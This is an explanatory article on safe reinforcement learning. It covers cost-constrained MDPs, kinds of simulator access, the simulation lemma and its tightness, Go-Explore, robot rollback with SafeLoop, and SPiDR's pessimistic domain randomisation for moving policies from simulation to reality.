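# Safe reinforcement learning with rewindable simulators and with learned world models

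## Simulators, learned models and what a safety guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and a rollout is one run of a policy. Researchers apply reinforcement learning to games, robots and self-driving vehicles, among other things.

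A robot that falls down a stairwell may be permanently damaged. An agent that explores on a real system must visit harmful states before it can learn to avoid them. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give this as one reason to train in simulation instead. The ideal tool is a rewindable simulator, a program that runs the environment and can save a state and return to it exactly. An agent can crash repeatedly in the simulator without damaging any hardware.

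For many tasks no such program exists, or the existing one is too crude. Engineers can then build a world model, which predicts what follows from an action and is usually learned from data. The agent practises on these predictions. Engineers can rewind a world model as easily as an engineered simulator, since both are programs, but they can't rewind the world it imitates. Collecting data in that world can cause damage, and the finished policy also runs there.

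### Rewards, costs and a limit

Most of the theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on anything that happened earlier.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at each step, the cost, which records harm. The problem then reads:

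maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected accumulated cost, and d is the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if J_C(π) is at most d. Many versions also discount the future, so a cost t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

Here, "safe" means only that a policy's expected cost stays under a threshold. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical plant that must stay below a maximum temperature. The designer attaches a high cost to every step above the maximum and looks for a policy that meets the threshold. Such a policy may still overheat the plant on a given day, because the constraint applies to the average over many runs. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one run out of fifty and nothing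 in the rest has an expected cost of 2, which satisfies a limit of 5.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts the expected-cost constraint with two stricter definitions of safety. Hard safety requires the constraint to hold at every step, while chance-constrained safety requires the agent to stay within the safe states for the whole run with at least a stated probability. There are further variants, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes their diversity as an obstacle to understanding the field.

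The definitions are related. Suppose each crash costs 1 and there is no discounting. The chance of at least one crash in a run cannot exceed the expected number of crashes, so an expected-cost limit of 0.01 keeps that chance to at most 1 in 100. A limit of 5 does not restrict it. A limit of exactly zero is equivalent to hard safety, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if no run with positive probability contains a crash.

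*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for the zero limit on these grounds. Most earlier work uses positive limits, such as 25 in the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium, and *SB-TRPO* objects that a positive limit mixes the problem statement with an algorithm setting. The objection is convincing when the cost represents a collision, but less so when it represents wear or minutes above a comfortable temperature. In a sufficiently random environment, there may also be no policy that meets a limit of zero.

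A policy can also meet a tight discounted limit and still crash late in most of its runs, because discounting gives late crashes little weight. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted total.

### Four kinds of access

How safely an agent can learn depends heavily on what its designer can do with the environment. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) compare several forms of access in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. The following list runs from the strongest form of access to the weakest, and their comparison includes the first three.

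- Sampling any state. The learner names any state and action, and receives a sample of the next state and the reward. The usual names are "generative model" and "global simulator".
- Returning to any visited state. The learner must first reach a state by acting, but can afterwards go back to it as often as it likes and continue from there. This is a "local simulator", and a program with a save function provides it.
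- Restarting episodes only. Every run begins at the start, and the learner watches whatever its policy brings about. Much laboratory work with physical robots is of this kind, with a person who carries the robot back.
- One unbroken stream of experience. There is no restart. Many production systems run this way, as Tangri and Calliess note when they list the limits of their own method.

A learner with stronger access can imitate weaker access by not using the extra powers, but the reverse does not hold. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves learning guarantees for local simulators that earlier work could not give for restarts alone. It also requires that the finished policy run without the simulator, which matters for a robot or a vehicle because it cannot undo an action after seeing the result.

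Mhammedi and colleagues treat planning in a learned model as a case of local simulator access, since an algorithm can use the model in place of the environment. Many world models give stronger access, because a program can feed in any state. However, this access is only to the model. The designer of a warehouse robot may have a world model that can be queried millions of times from arbitrary states, but a real robot that restarts only when somebody picks it up.

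In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit statements of where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator rests on assumptions about its data and how it generalises. Their definition of a world model covers predictions of the next internal state and observation, the reward, the safety cost and events such as the end of a run. They add that a model can contain enough information to predict reward and still lack a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. For example, a delivery robot's model might predict travel times very well but no longer represent an obstacle behind a pillar.

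Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of such a model. A planner can use it during deployment to compare possible action sequences. A learning algorithm can train a policy on imagined rollouts and then discard the model, although the policy may retain the model's errors. An evaluator can run a finished policy inside the model to see how it behaves, but the result is of little use if the model shares data and blind spots with the policy.

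### A corridor that destroys machines

Suppose a machine must pass through a corridor of 20 steps. At each step, one of two actions moves it forward and the other destroys it, and nothing about the actions indicates which is which.

A learner without prior knowledge has to find the safe action at each step by trial. Its first attempt at each step destroys a machine with probability one half and reveals the right action, so over 20 steps it destroys 10 machines on average. If a coin toss set the safe action at each step, no algorithm can lower that average without information from elsewhere. This is why methods that learn on the real system usually begin with a known-safe policy, a cautious policy that is assumed, or has been shown in tests, to respect the cost limit.

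With an exact simulator the learner destroys no real machines. It still destroys simulated ones, and the kind of access determines how much work this takes:

- If the learner can sample any state, it needs 20 queries. One query per step settles which action is safe.
- If it can return to visited states, it needs about 30 simulated actions on average: 20 successful ones and 10 failures, each followed by a return to the same spot.
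- If it can only restart, it must walk back to the point of failure each time. The average rises to 125.

In one unbroken stream, with one machine, the learner reaches the far end with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

Suppose the designer has no simulator, only a log of safe runs recorded by an experienced operator. The log covers the 20 safe actions and none of the other 20. A neural network trained on this log still returns a prediction for every action, because it returns an output for any input. For the untried actions, the prediction depends on how the network happens to generalise. If every logged action moved the machine forward, the network might well predict that the untried ones do too, perhaps faster. A planner that searches the model for the highest score would then choose them. This is called model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in a model by using the model's errors.

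More computation does not close this gap, because the missing information is in the real corridor. Recording all the untried actions there would destroy 20 machines.

The standard response is pessimism, which means treating uncertain predictions as if they were bad so that the agent avoids situations the model cannot predict reliably. This uncertainty is epistemic: it comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive, unlike the randomness of a die, which more data does not reduce. One common way to detect it is to compare several models and see where they disagree. Tangri and Calliess describe a method that adds a penalty to the training objective in proportion to the disagreement among randomised simulators.

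In the corridor, pessimism gives the right answer at all 20 steps. In a different corridor, where some untried action was a harmless shortcut, the pessimistic agent would never find it and would earn less reward, which is often acceptable. The bigger weakness is how uncertainty is measured. Five models trained on the same log may all generalise in the same wrong way. Their predictions for the untried action then match, so the penalty is close to zero where it should be large.

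### How a small model error becomes a large cost error

The corridor model had no data on half of the actions. If a model is instead nearly right everywhere, we might hope that a policy that is safe in the model is nearly safe in the world. The simulation lemma makes this precise. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's work on efficient exploration and call it a foundational result in reinforcement learning.

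We consider one fixed policy and assume that the model and the real environment assign the same costs. The two may still differ in where runs start and in how likely each next state is. We write ε0 for the share of probability that would have to move to turn one starting distribution into the other. We write ε_T for the same measure applied to the next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with later visits discounted.

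If no step costs more than c_max, no run can cost more than c_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1-γ). A single misplaced state can change the cost of everything after it by at most the same amount.

Now picture a run that begins in the model and switches to the real environment after some number of steps. Switch at once and the expected cost is the real cost; never switch and it is the model's cost. Each time we delay the switch by one step, we replace exactly one real transition by a modelled one. On average over the discounted run, that replacement misplaces a share ε_T of the probability, and each misplaced share changes the later cost by at most c_max/(1-γ). The replacement at step t affects costs from the following step onward, so it counts with weight γ^(t+1). The weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1-γ). Adding the error from the starting states gives:

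difference in expected cost ≤ c_max/(1-γ) × (ε0 + γ ε_T/(1-γ))

Tangri and Calliess prove the lemma in this form and use the right-hand side to measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference in behavior between a simulator or model and the real environment. The argument centers on a quantity that *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes as a discounted sum of single-step prediction errors.

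Suppose c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε0 = 0, and the model misplaces one thousandth of the probability at each step, so ε_T = 0.001. Few learned models of complicated systems would be this accurate. The highest possible cost is 100, and the bound is 100 × 0.099 = 9.9. This is useless for a cost limit of 5, because the lemma allows a policy that incurs no cost in the model to cost almost twice the limit in reality. Even for this policy, ε_T would have to fall to about 0.0005 to guarantee a cost within the limit.

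Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic, though for these numbers the difference is small. The usual proof allows the model to misplace another 0.001 of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions, which is at least 0.999^t after t steps. Their bound requires the one-step error to stay below the cap in every state, whereas the version above requires this only of the average error. With c_max = 1, ε0 = 0 and an error of 0.001, the two bounds compare as follows.

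| γ | Highest possible cost | Usual lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

The length of the task matters most. At γ = 0.9, where the agent looks about ten steps ahead, a good model gives a useful guarantee. At γ = 0.999, the usual lemma rules out almost nothing, and the improved lemma still allows half of the maximum.

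Lobel and Parr's figure is the best possible without more assumptions, because they construct a pair of two-state problems that attains it. In terms of costs, their example is a machine that, in the real environment, fails with probability 0.001 at each step and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. In the model it never fails, so the model's expected cost is 0, while the real one is 9.0. This kind of error is plausible, since a log of 1,000 steps from the real machine would contain no failures with a probability of about 37 per cent.

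Many real errors do much less harm than this. For example, confusing two states that lead to the same future cost has no effect. The lemma covers the worst case because a bound on probabilities alone doesn't show which states the model confuses.

The average in ε_T depends on the policy. In the corridor, a policy that keeps to the recorded actions has ε_T = 0, and the model predicts its cost exactly. If a policy takes an untried action, the error at that step may be as large as 1. A designer who tests the model on logged data therefore measures its accuracy for the policy that produced the log. The accuracy may be quite different for the new policy that training finds, and measuring it requires real transitions from the states the new policy visits.

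### Questions to ask of a guarantee

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often state theorems that sound alike and differ a great deal in what they cover. Four questions separate them.

- Does the guarantee cover training or deployment? *SB-TRPO* concerns the finished policy and assumes that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting, where violations during exploration do no damage. By contrast, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy that the learner executes along the way to respect the cost limit. A method that destroys ten machines in the corridor and then delivers a perfect policy passes by the first standard and fails by the second.
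- Does it limit the expected cost, or does it hold at every step? A phrase such as "with high probability" does not settle this. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* the probability refers to the randomness of the learning process: with probability at least 1-2δ, all the executed policies meet the limit on expected cost. An individual run of such a policy may exceed the limit even when the theorem holds. Its experiments, moreover, can only estimate expected cost, from a finite number of evaluation runs.
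- Does it apply to the model or to the world? A proof about a policy's cost inside a simulator transfers to reality only with a bound on the sim-to-real gap. Some methods assume that the real environment lies within a given range of simulated ones, and then everything depends on whether it does. Others test the policy against data from the real system.
- On what assumptions? Tangri and Calliess, whose guarantee is for the real environment and holds however inaccurate the simulator is, still need a safe policy to start from, a known ceiling on costs, and independent runs from a fixed starting distribution in an environment that does not change. Some assumptions of this kind are easy to check on a laboratory robot. A plant that runs all year without a restart, and whose parts wear out, violates at least two of them.

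## Go-Explore and the value of returning to a saved state

In the corridor, a learner that could return to visited states needed about 30 actions on average, while one that could only restart needed 125. The gap widens with the corridor's length, and at 1,000 steps the averages would be 1,500 and about 251,000.

Go-Explore is a family of algorithms that uses the ability to return to a saved state. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tested it on Atari video games that earlier algorithms played badly, such as Montezuma's Revenge. In that game the player has to get through many rooms of traps and rarely scores points, so an agent that acts at random receives almost no feedback.

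Ecoffet and colleagues blame the earlier failures on two faults. Algorithms lost track of promising places they had already reached ("detachment"). They also added random actions throughout each run, so the agent often failed to get back to a distant place ("derailment"). For example, if an agent takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, only 0.6 per cent of its attempts at a 100-step route will contain no random actions.

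### How Go-Explore works

The algorithm keeps an archive of states, which at first contains only the opening state of the game. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive at random, with better odds for states that look promising.
2. Return to it by loading the saved state into the simulator. The earlier preprint, *Go-Explore* (2019), specifies that the algorithm adds no random exploration on the way back.
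3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions. The agent repeats its previous action 95 per cent of the time, so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Update the archive with any new kinds of state, and with better routes to old ones.

A game has too many states to store one by one, so the algorithm groups them into cells. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse grey picture and puts states with identical pictures in the same cell. When it finds a route to a known cell that is shorter or scores higher than the old route, it keeps the new one instead.

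This exploration phase yields sequences of actions that work only as long as the game responds exactly as before. A second phase, robustification, turns them into a policy that plays without saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues use the sequences as demonstrations, training an agent first from points near the end of a demonstration and then from earlier and earlier ones. During training, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so the agent has to learn to cope with this.

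The second phase also reveals when a route succeeded by luck. Suppose a route crosses 20 ledges, and even the best policy crosses each ledge only one time in ten. An algorithm that saves before each ledge needs about 200 attempts to cross all 20, and its archive then contains a complete successful run. A fresh run from the start succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be unable to repeat some lucky sequences, though this was not a major obstacle in their experiments. On a task with real hazards, a designer who judged a route by its best recorded run would badly underestimate the danger.

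### Scores with and without saved states

Ecoffet and colleagues ran both phases on eleven difficult games. The final policies beat the average human score in all eleven and the best earlier algorithm in ten. In the eleventh, Go-Explore and the earlier algorithm both reached the maximum score. The table gives the mean scores for the two hardest games.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
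| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, restoring states | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, restoring states, with domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, returning by policy, with domain knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

"Domain knowledge" means that the cells record the agent's room and position instead of a shrunken image. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also record the level and the keys the agent holds. The version in the last row trains a policy to return to a chosen cell by playing the game, and never loads a saved state.

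With domain knowledge, the version of Go-Explore that restores states scored about 18 times as high as the policy-based version in one game and 5 times as high in the other. These ratios only roughly measure the benefit of restoring states, because the two versions also explore and train differently, and the policy-based version's scores were still rising when its training ended. The policy-based version still beat both the average human and the best earlier algorithm, so the idea of returning before exploring works without a save function.

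Go-Explore also solved a task in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on the correct one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and was rewarded only for doing so. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, received no reward in a billion frames, whereas Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. Go-Explore's cells relied on information from inside the simulator, such as whether the gripper held the object, and the experiment did not include a physical arm.

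The Atari scores are now mainly of historical interest, although in 2024 Mhammedi and colleagues wrote that agents trained without saved states still lagged behind on Montezuma's Revenge. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the method by replacing Go-Explore's game-specific rules for choosing a state with a general one. With some probability, the algorithm draws a batch of saved states and restarts from the one whose value the agent is most uncertain about. With these restarts, double DQN, a fairly simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action, reached a superhuman score on Montezuma's Revenge. In Deep Sea, a small test problem that demands exploration, many agents solved the task with the restarts but got no reward without them.

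Researchers call this way of learning "local planning". It needs only a save function, according to *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021). Sampling arbitrary states is harder because, as Yin and colleagues point out, the learner would have to know beforehand which positions and speeds of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are valid frames of a game.

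### What saved states make provable

Go-Explore comes without a guarantee. Mhammedi and colleagues prove one for a different algorithm, SimGolf, on two conditions:

- The learner has a list of candidate value functions, and the correct one is on it. A value function gives, for each state and action, the total reward still to come if the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- The environment has a low "coverability coefficient", C_cov. This means that some fixed mixture of states and actions exists such that no policy visits any part of it more than C_cov times as often as the mixture contains it. With a low coefficient, new policies cannot keep leading the learner into completely unfamiliar territory.

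SimGolf then finds, with probability at least 1-δ, a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most

H⁵ × C_cov² × log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴

where H is the number of steps in a run and |Q| is the number of candidates on the list. The number of states does not appear. The theorem therefore covers a robot with a camera, which may never receive the same image twice.

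In the proof, saved states let the learner test candidates in a random environment. The learner compares a candidate's prediction for an action with the reward received plus the candidate's own prediction for the next state. When the environment is random, one try is not enough to tell whether they match. Suppose an action leads to an outcome of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A candidate that correctly predicts the average, 0.5, still has a squared difference of 0.25 on every try. From a saved state, the learner can repeat the action 100 times and compare the prediction with the average outcome. The expected squared difference then falls to 0.0025, while for a candidate that wrongly predicts 0.9 it is still about 0.16.

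The guarantee is far from practical. For a run of 10 steps with C_cov = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 billion samples before including the logarithm and the constants. No one knows how to carry out SimGolf's search through the candidates efficiently, either. Mhammedi and colleagues offer a second algorithm, RVFS, that avoids this search but needs stronger conditions. Its bound grows with H²³/ε¹³, which is 10³⁶ for the same run. They conjecture, but do not prove, that saved states are necessary, in the sense that their two conditions would not suffice for a learner that can only restart.

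### What even strong access cannot do

Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider a learner that starts with a list of candidate policies but no candidate value functions, in problems where total reward lies between 0 and 1. They prove that for every run length H, there are such problems with C_cov = 2, and a list of 2^H policies, on which any deterministic algorithm that chooses from the list needs exponentially many samples in H to come within 1/8 of the best policy.

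This holds even if the learner can sample any state. It also holds if the list is "policy complete", meaning that whenever the learner could improve a policy on the list by choosing the best action at one step, the list contains a policy that makes that choice.

The proof uses a combination lock, which resembles the corridor. A wrong action in the corridor destroyed the machine at once, but in the lock it leads onto a second track that looks the same as the first. The learner discovers the mistake only at the last step, where the right sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 and any other sequence earns 0.

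Each state shows the learner an image from a collection too large to exhaust, so almost every image is new. If the states were recognisable, the learner could keep track of where it had been and open the lock fairly quickly. Returning to a saved state does not help a learner that cannot tell which of its saved states are on the right track. Naming states at random is no better, because the wrong track has 2^H times as many images as the right one. With H = 20, about one image in a million belongs to the right track.

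This example does not contradict SimGolf's guarantee. SimGolf's bound includes the logarithm of the number of value functions on its list, and a list that covered all such locks would be so long that this logarithm would grow exponentially with H.

The result also applies to testing. If the reward of 1 represents a disaster that follows one particular sequence of actions, with no visible warning along the way, a tester may need an exponential number of runs to find it, even with a perfect simulator and unlimited saves. Many physical failures do have warning signs that a search can follow, such as a shrinking distance to an obstacle. When there are no such signs, a search that finds no disaster is weak evidence that none exists.

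Some designers can also start runs from a varied collection of states known to cover the environment well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this is not enough by itself if the best policy may be missing from the list of candidate policies, but they left open what happens if the list contains it. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Li (2026) reports that the number of samples needed still grows exponentially, either with H or, under a stricter coverage condition, with √H. For H = 100, ignoring constants, this is the difference between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰ samples. Li obtained the results with the language model GPT 5.6 Pro and only sketches the proofs that so many samples are necessary, so they need independent checking.

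Saved states and a well-spread collection of starting points are more useful together. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a learner with both needs only a polynomial number of samples, whatever set of policies it chooses from. The theorem covers environments with a small number of underlying states, each of which can produce many images. Saved states allow the learner to work backwards from the last step. It repeatedly tries the same actions from two images and compares the rewards, which helps it group images by underlying state.

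### What this gives safety work

With a rewindable simulator, a designer can save the moment when a child runs into the road and let the policy drive on from there 1,000 times. The share of runs that end in a collision is an estimate of the risk at that moment. Methods for estimating rare crashes build on the same idea.

The designer can also compare two actions, such as braking and swerving, from exactly the same state. Yin and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm, TRPO, whose "vine" method uses saved states to get better estimates of value. The comparison is more precise if the simulator replays the same random events in both branches. Suppose swerving leads to a crash in 10 per cent of futures and braking in 9 per cent, and swerving crashes in every future where braking does. Matched branches then need only about a seventeenth as many rollouts as independent ones to measure the difference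 with the same precision.

Disasters in the simulator waste only computing time, so a designer can collect them deliberately and train a policy to avoid what leads to them. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a future version of Go-Explore might learn to explore safely in the real world by "mining diverse catastrophes in simulation", but they had not tried this.

Saved states can also help a learner meet a cost limit. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) studies this problem for very large state spaces, assuming that the expected reward and cost of every policy are linear functions of d known features. With high probability, its algorithm returns a policy that stays fully within the limit and earns a reward within ε of the best such policy. The number of simulator queries is polynomial in d and grows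 with 1/ε³.

Staying strictly within the limit can take far more data than staying within it up to a small excess. Tian and colleagues cite sample bounds for problems with few states that differ by a factor of 1/((1-γ)²ζ²), where ζ is the margin between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 10 out of a possible 100, the strict bound is 100 times larger.

Their guarantee also applies only to a mixture policy, which draws one of many policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. The limit holds for the average over this draw, so some of the policies in the mixture may exceed it.

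All of these results are about the simulator. More rollouts from saved states give a better estimate of the simulated cost, but they don't narrow the sim-to-real gap. Similarly, a collection of simulated disasters leaves out any that the simulator can't produce, such as skids on black ice if it doesn't model black ice.

### Moving a real arm back

A physical robot can't be reset to a saved state, but it can retrace some of its movements. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to protect robots that run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It adds two components and leaves the model unchanged.

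The first is a risk predictor. It uses recent camera images, joint positions and the proposed action to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it may come. It makes separate estimates for hazards to the robot's body, such as a collision or a jammed arm, and for hazards to objects, such as dropping or knocking over a cup.

About once a second, the second component, a small decision policy, chooses one of three responses:

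- "Noop": carry on.
- "Record": store the current joint positions as a waypoint.
- "Rollback": move the arm back to a stored waypoint with low predicted risk, along a path checked for collisions, and ask the model for a new action. The model chooses its actions partly at random, so it may take a different course the second time.

In simulation, Lou and colleagues ran 24 tasks 16 times each. With a model called π0, the share of runs with a body hazard fell from 20.8 to 5.2 per cent, and the share with an object hazard fell from 30.2 to 6.8 per cent. Task success hardly changed, going from 59.4 to 59.6 per cent.

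A second experiment tested whether the arm needs to move back before the system tries a new action. When the system drew a new action without moving the arm back, 16.6 per cent of runs still had a body hazard and 13.5 per cent had an object hazard. An arm already wedged against something often stays wedged whatever action comes next. In these simulated runs, however, SafeLoop could restore the simulator's state when the ordinary return movement failed, which is impossible on physical hardware.

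The physical tests are therefore more informative. Lou and colleagues used three tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), with 25 rollouts each. They retrained the risk predictor on labelled images from the real robot but kept the decision policy from simulation. Hazards fell by about 78 per cent on average, and the robot completed the tasks about as often as before.

That is a large reduction, but 25 rollouts per task are too few to estimate the remaining hazard rate precisely. Even if all 25 were free of hazards, the true rate could be as high as about one run in nine, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. SafeLoop also has no formal guarantee. A waypoint counts as "safe" if the predicted risk was below a threshold, and the prediction can be wrong.

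The state of the task includes the cups, the cloth and the drawer as well as the arm. A rewindable simulator restores all of them, whereas SafeLoop restores only the arm's pose. If the arm knocks over a cup, SafeLoop can return the arm to where it was two seconds earlier, but the cup stays on its side and its contents stay on the table. Lou and colleagues count such irreversible changes as hazards or failures. Rollback therefore has to begin before the damage occurs, so the predictor must give the alarm in time.

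The return movement also happens in the real world, where it takes time and may disturb other objects. By the time the model tries again, the scene may have changed, so its two attempts are not branches from the same state. To compare two ways of grasping a cup fairly, somebody would have to put the cup back exactly where it stood.

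## SPiDR and Dejavu, two ways to move a policy out of an imperfect simulator

Before running a simulator-trained policy on a real machine, a designer needs some assurance about its cost there. Two recent methods, SPiDR and Dejavu, address this sim-to-real gap. SPiDR accounts for the gap during training by steering the agent away from situations where the simulator may be wrong. Dejavu tests each finished policy before it replaces the one already running the real system, using recordings of that current policy.

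### Training in many simulators at once

Nobody knows the exact friction of a warehouse floor or strength of a worn motor. In domain randomisation, the designer gives a range for each such quantity, and the computer draws many simulators from these ranges and trains one policy in all of them. A policy that copes with every simulated floor has a fair chance of coping with the real one. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard tool for moving policies from simulation to reality. It is popular partly because it is simple to run many simulators in parallel and pool the data.

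If the task has a cost limit d, we can maximise the average reward over the simulators while keeping the average cost at or below d, but the resulting policy may still exceed d in the real environment. Suppose d is 5, and a policy incurs a cost of 2 in each of nine simulators and 20 in a tenth, which has a slippery floor. The average cost is 3.8, which satisfies the limit, but if the real floor is slippery too, the policy will incur a cost of about 20.

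The average can also be too low because all the simulators err in the same direction. As and colleagues construct a small example in which the agent makes one choice and then stays for ever in one of two states. In the hazardous state it collects a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and in the harmless state it collects neither. The bold action leads to the hazardous state slightly more often than the cautious one. In reality, both actions lead there slightly more often than in the simulators. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 5 percentage points, the expected costs are:

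| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 54.45 | 59.40 |
| Cautious | 49.50 | 54.45 |

The limit in this example is 54.45. Both actions stay within it in simulation, so the agent picks the bold one for its higher reward and exceeds the limit in reality by 9 per cent. Such examples exist however small the simulators' error is, although the excess shrinks with the error.

Wider ranges don't always help. In tests with a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, and the policies still exceeded the cost limit in the test environment. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) warn that very wide ranges can include scenarios that no policy can solve, which makes training noisier and can make the policy worse.

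Robust optimisation is stricter because the policy must meet the limit in the worst simulator in the range. Some of these methods come with proofs, but they are hard to run on large problems. The training algorithm has to look for the worst simulator while it improves the policy, and the worst simulator for reward may not be the worst for cost. SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the ordinary training procedure and changes only the cost.

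### From a bound to a penalty

SPiDR's proof starts from a variant of the simulation lemma. The original lemma measures the share of probability that a model misplaces, regardless of how far it is misplaced. A simulator without randomness that puts a car one millimetre from its true position therefore misplaces all of the probability. SPiDR instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the misplaced probability would have to move. By this measure, the same simulator has an error of one millimetre.

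The measure is useful only if a small displacement has a small effect on cost. The proof therefore assumes a constant L such that the expected future cost changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states. As in the argument for the simulation lemma, we replace one real transition at a time by a simulated one. If the two next-state distributions are a distance D apart, each replacement changes the later cost by at most L × D. We discount these changes and add them up, which gives

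real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1-γ) × D̄

where D̄ is the average of D over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with later visits discounted. The bound holds for each simulator, so it also holds on average over all of them.

Suppose moving a car by one centimetre changes its future cost by at most 0.5, and the simulators are off by 0.1 centimetres at each step. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.95. If the limit is 5, the policy's simulated cost can then be at most 0.05.

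However, D̄ depends on where the policy goes, and an agent can lower it by keeping to states that the simulators predict well. SPiDR gives the agent a reason to do this by adding the error to the cost of each step:

penalised cost = c(s,a) + γL × D_max(s,a)

Here c(s,a) is the ordinary cost of action a in state s, and D_max(s,a) is the largest distance between the real environment and any simulator in the range. The penalty in the paper by As and colleagues has the larger factor γL/(1-γ), which is also safe but more cautious than the bound requires. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average penalised cost is at most d.

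The safety theorem follows from the bound. The penalties use the worst simulator at every step, so the total a policy accumulates is at least as large as the bound's second term. The real cost is therefore at most the penalised simulated cost, which the training constraint keeps at or below d.

This guarantee covers the expected cost in deployment but not the reward. It also assumes that some policy can meet the penalised limit. The assumption about L is demanding because many safety costs jump. If touching an obstacle has a cost of 1 and narrowly missing it has a cost of 0, the expected future cost generally jumps at the obstacle's edge, and no finite L exists. The costs in SPiDR's robot experiments have jumps of this kind.

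### Where the practice departs from the proof

The designer cannot compute this penalty because L and D_max depend on the unknown real environment. SPiDR uses a substitute that needs only simulators. At each step of a rollout, it gives the current state and action to n further simulators from the range, and each predicts the next state. It computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a joint angle, and adds the variances to get v(s,a). SPiDR then uses c(s,a) + λ × v(s,a) in place of c(s,a), where λ is a constant that the designer chooses.

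The procedure relies on the strongest kind of access, because it places simulators with different physics in the same arbitrary state. In three simulated tasks, As and colleagues found that eight simulators were enough to stay within the limit, and that even 32 slowed training only slightly.

When a moving cart has to balance a pole, v is largest when the pole is nearly upright. A tiny difference in physics then decides which way the pole falls, so it makes sense for the agent to be careful there. But simulators that all leave out tyre slip can make the same wrong prediction, like the five models of the corridor.

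The substitute can also be overly conservative. Each simulator contributes one random prediction, so v includes ordinary chance as well as epistemic uncertainty. If the next state depends on the roll of a simulated die, the predictions differ even when all the simulators have identical and correct physics.

As and colleagues do prove a connection between v and the true distance. With high probability, D_max is at most a multiple of v plus a remainder, part of which does not shrink as n grows. The proof needs two important assumptions:

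- The real environment is close to the average of the simulators. The measure of closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real system can do something that none of the simulators can.
- The sampled next states always differ by at least some minimum amount. This excludes the dangerous case of simulators that agree exactly on a wrong prediction. As and colleagues consider the assumption mild, because real machines and sensors are noisy.

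Under these assumptions, v never falls below a positive minimum, so a large enough λ also covers the remainder. However, the right λ depends on L and on how wrong the simulators are, which the designer doesn't know.

In practice the designer tunes λ. As and colleagues start with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, train a policy, and run it on the real robot. They then lower λ step by step until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the first λ is large enough, the first policy on the robot is safe, and later trials only recover lost reward.

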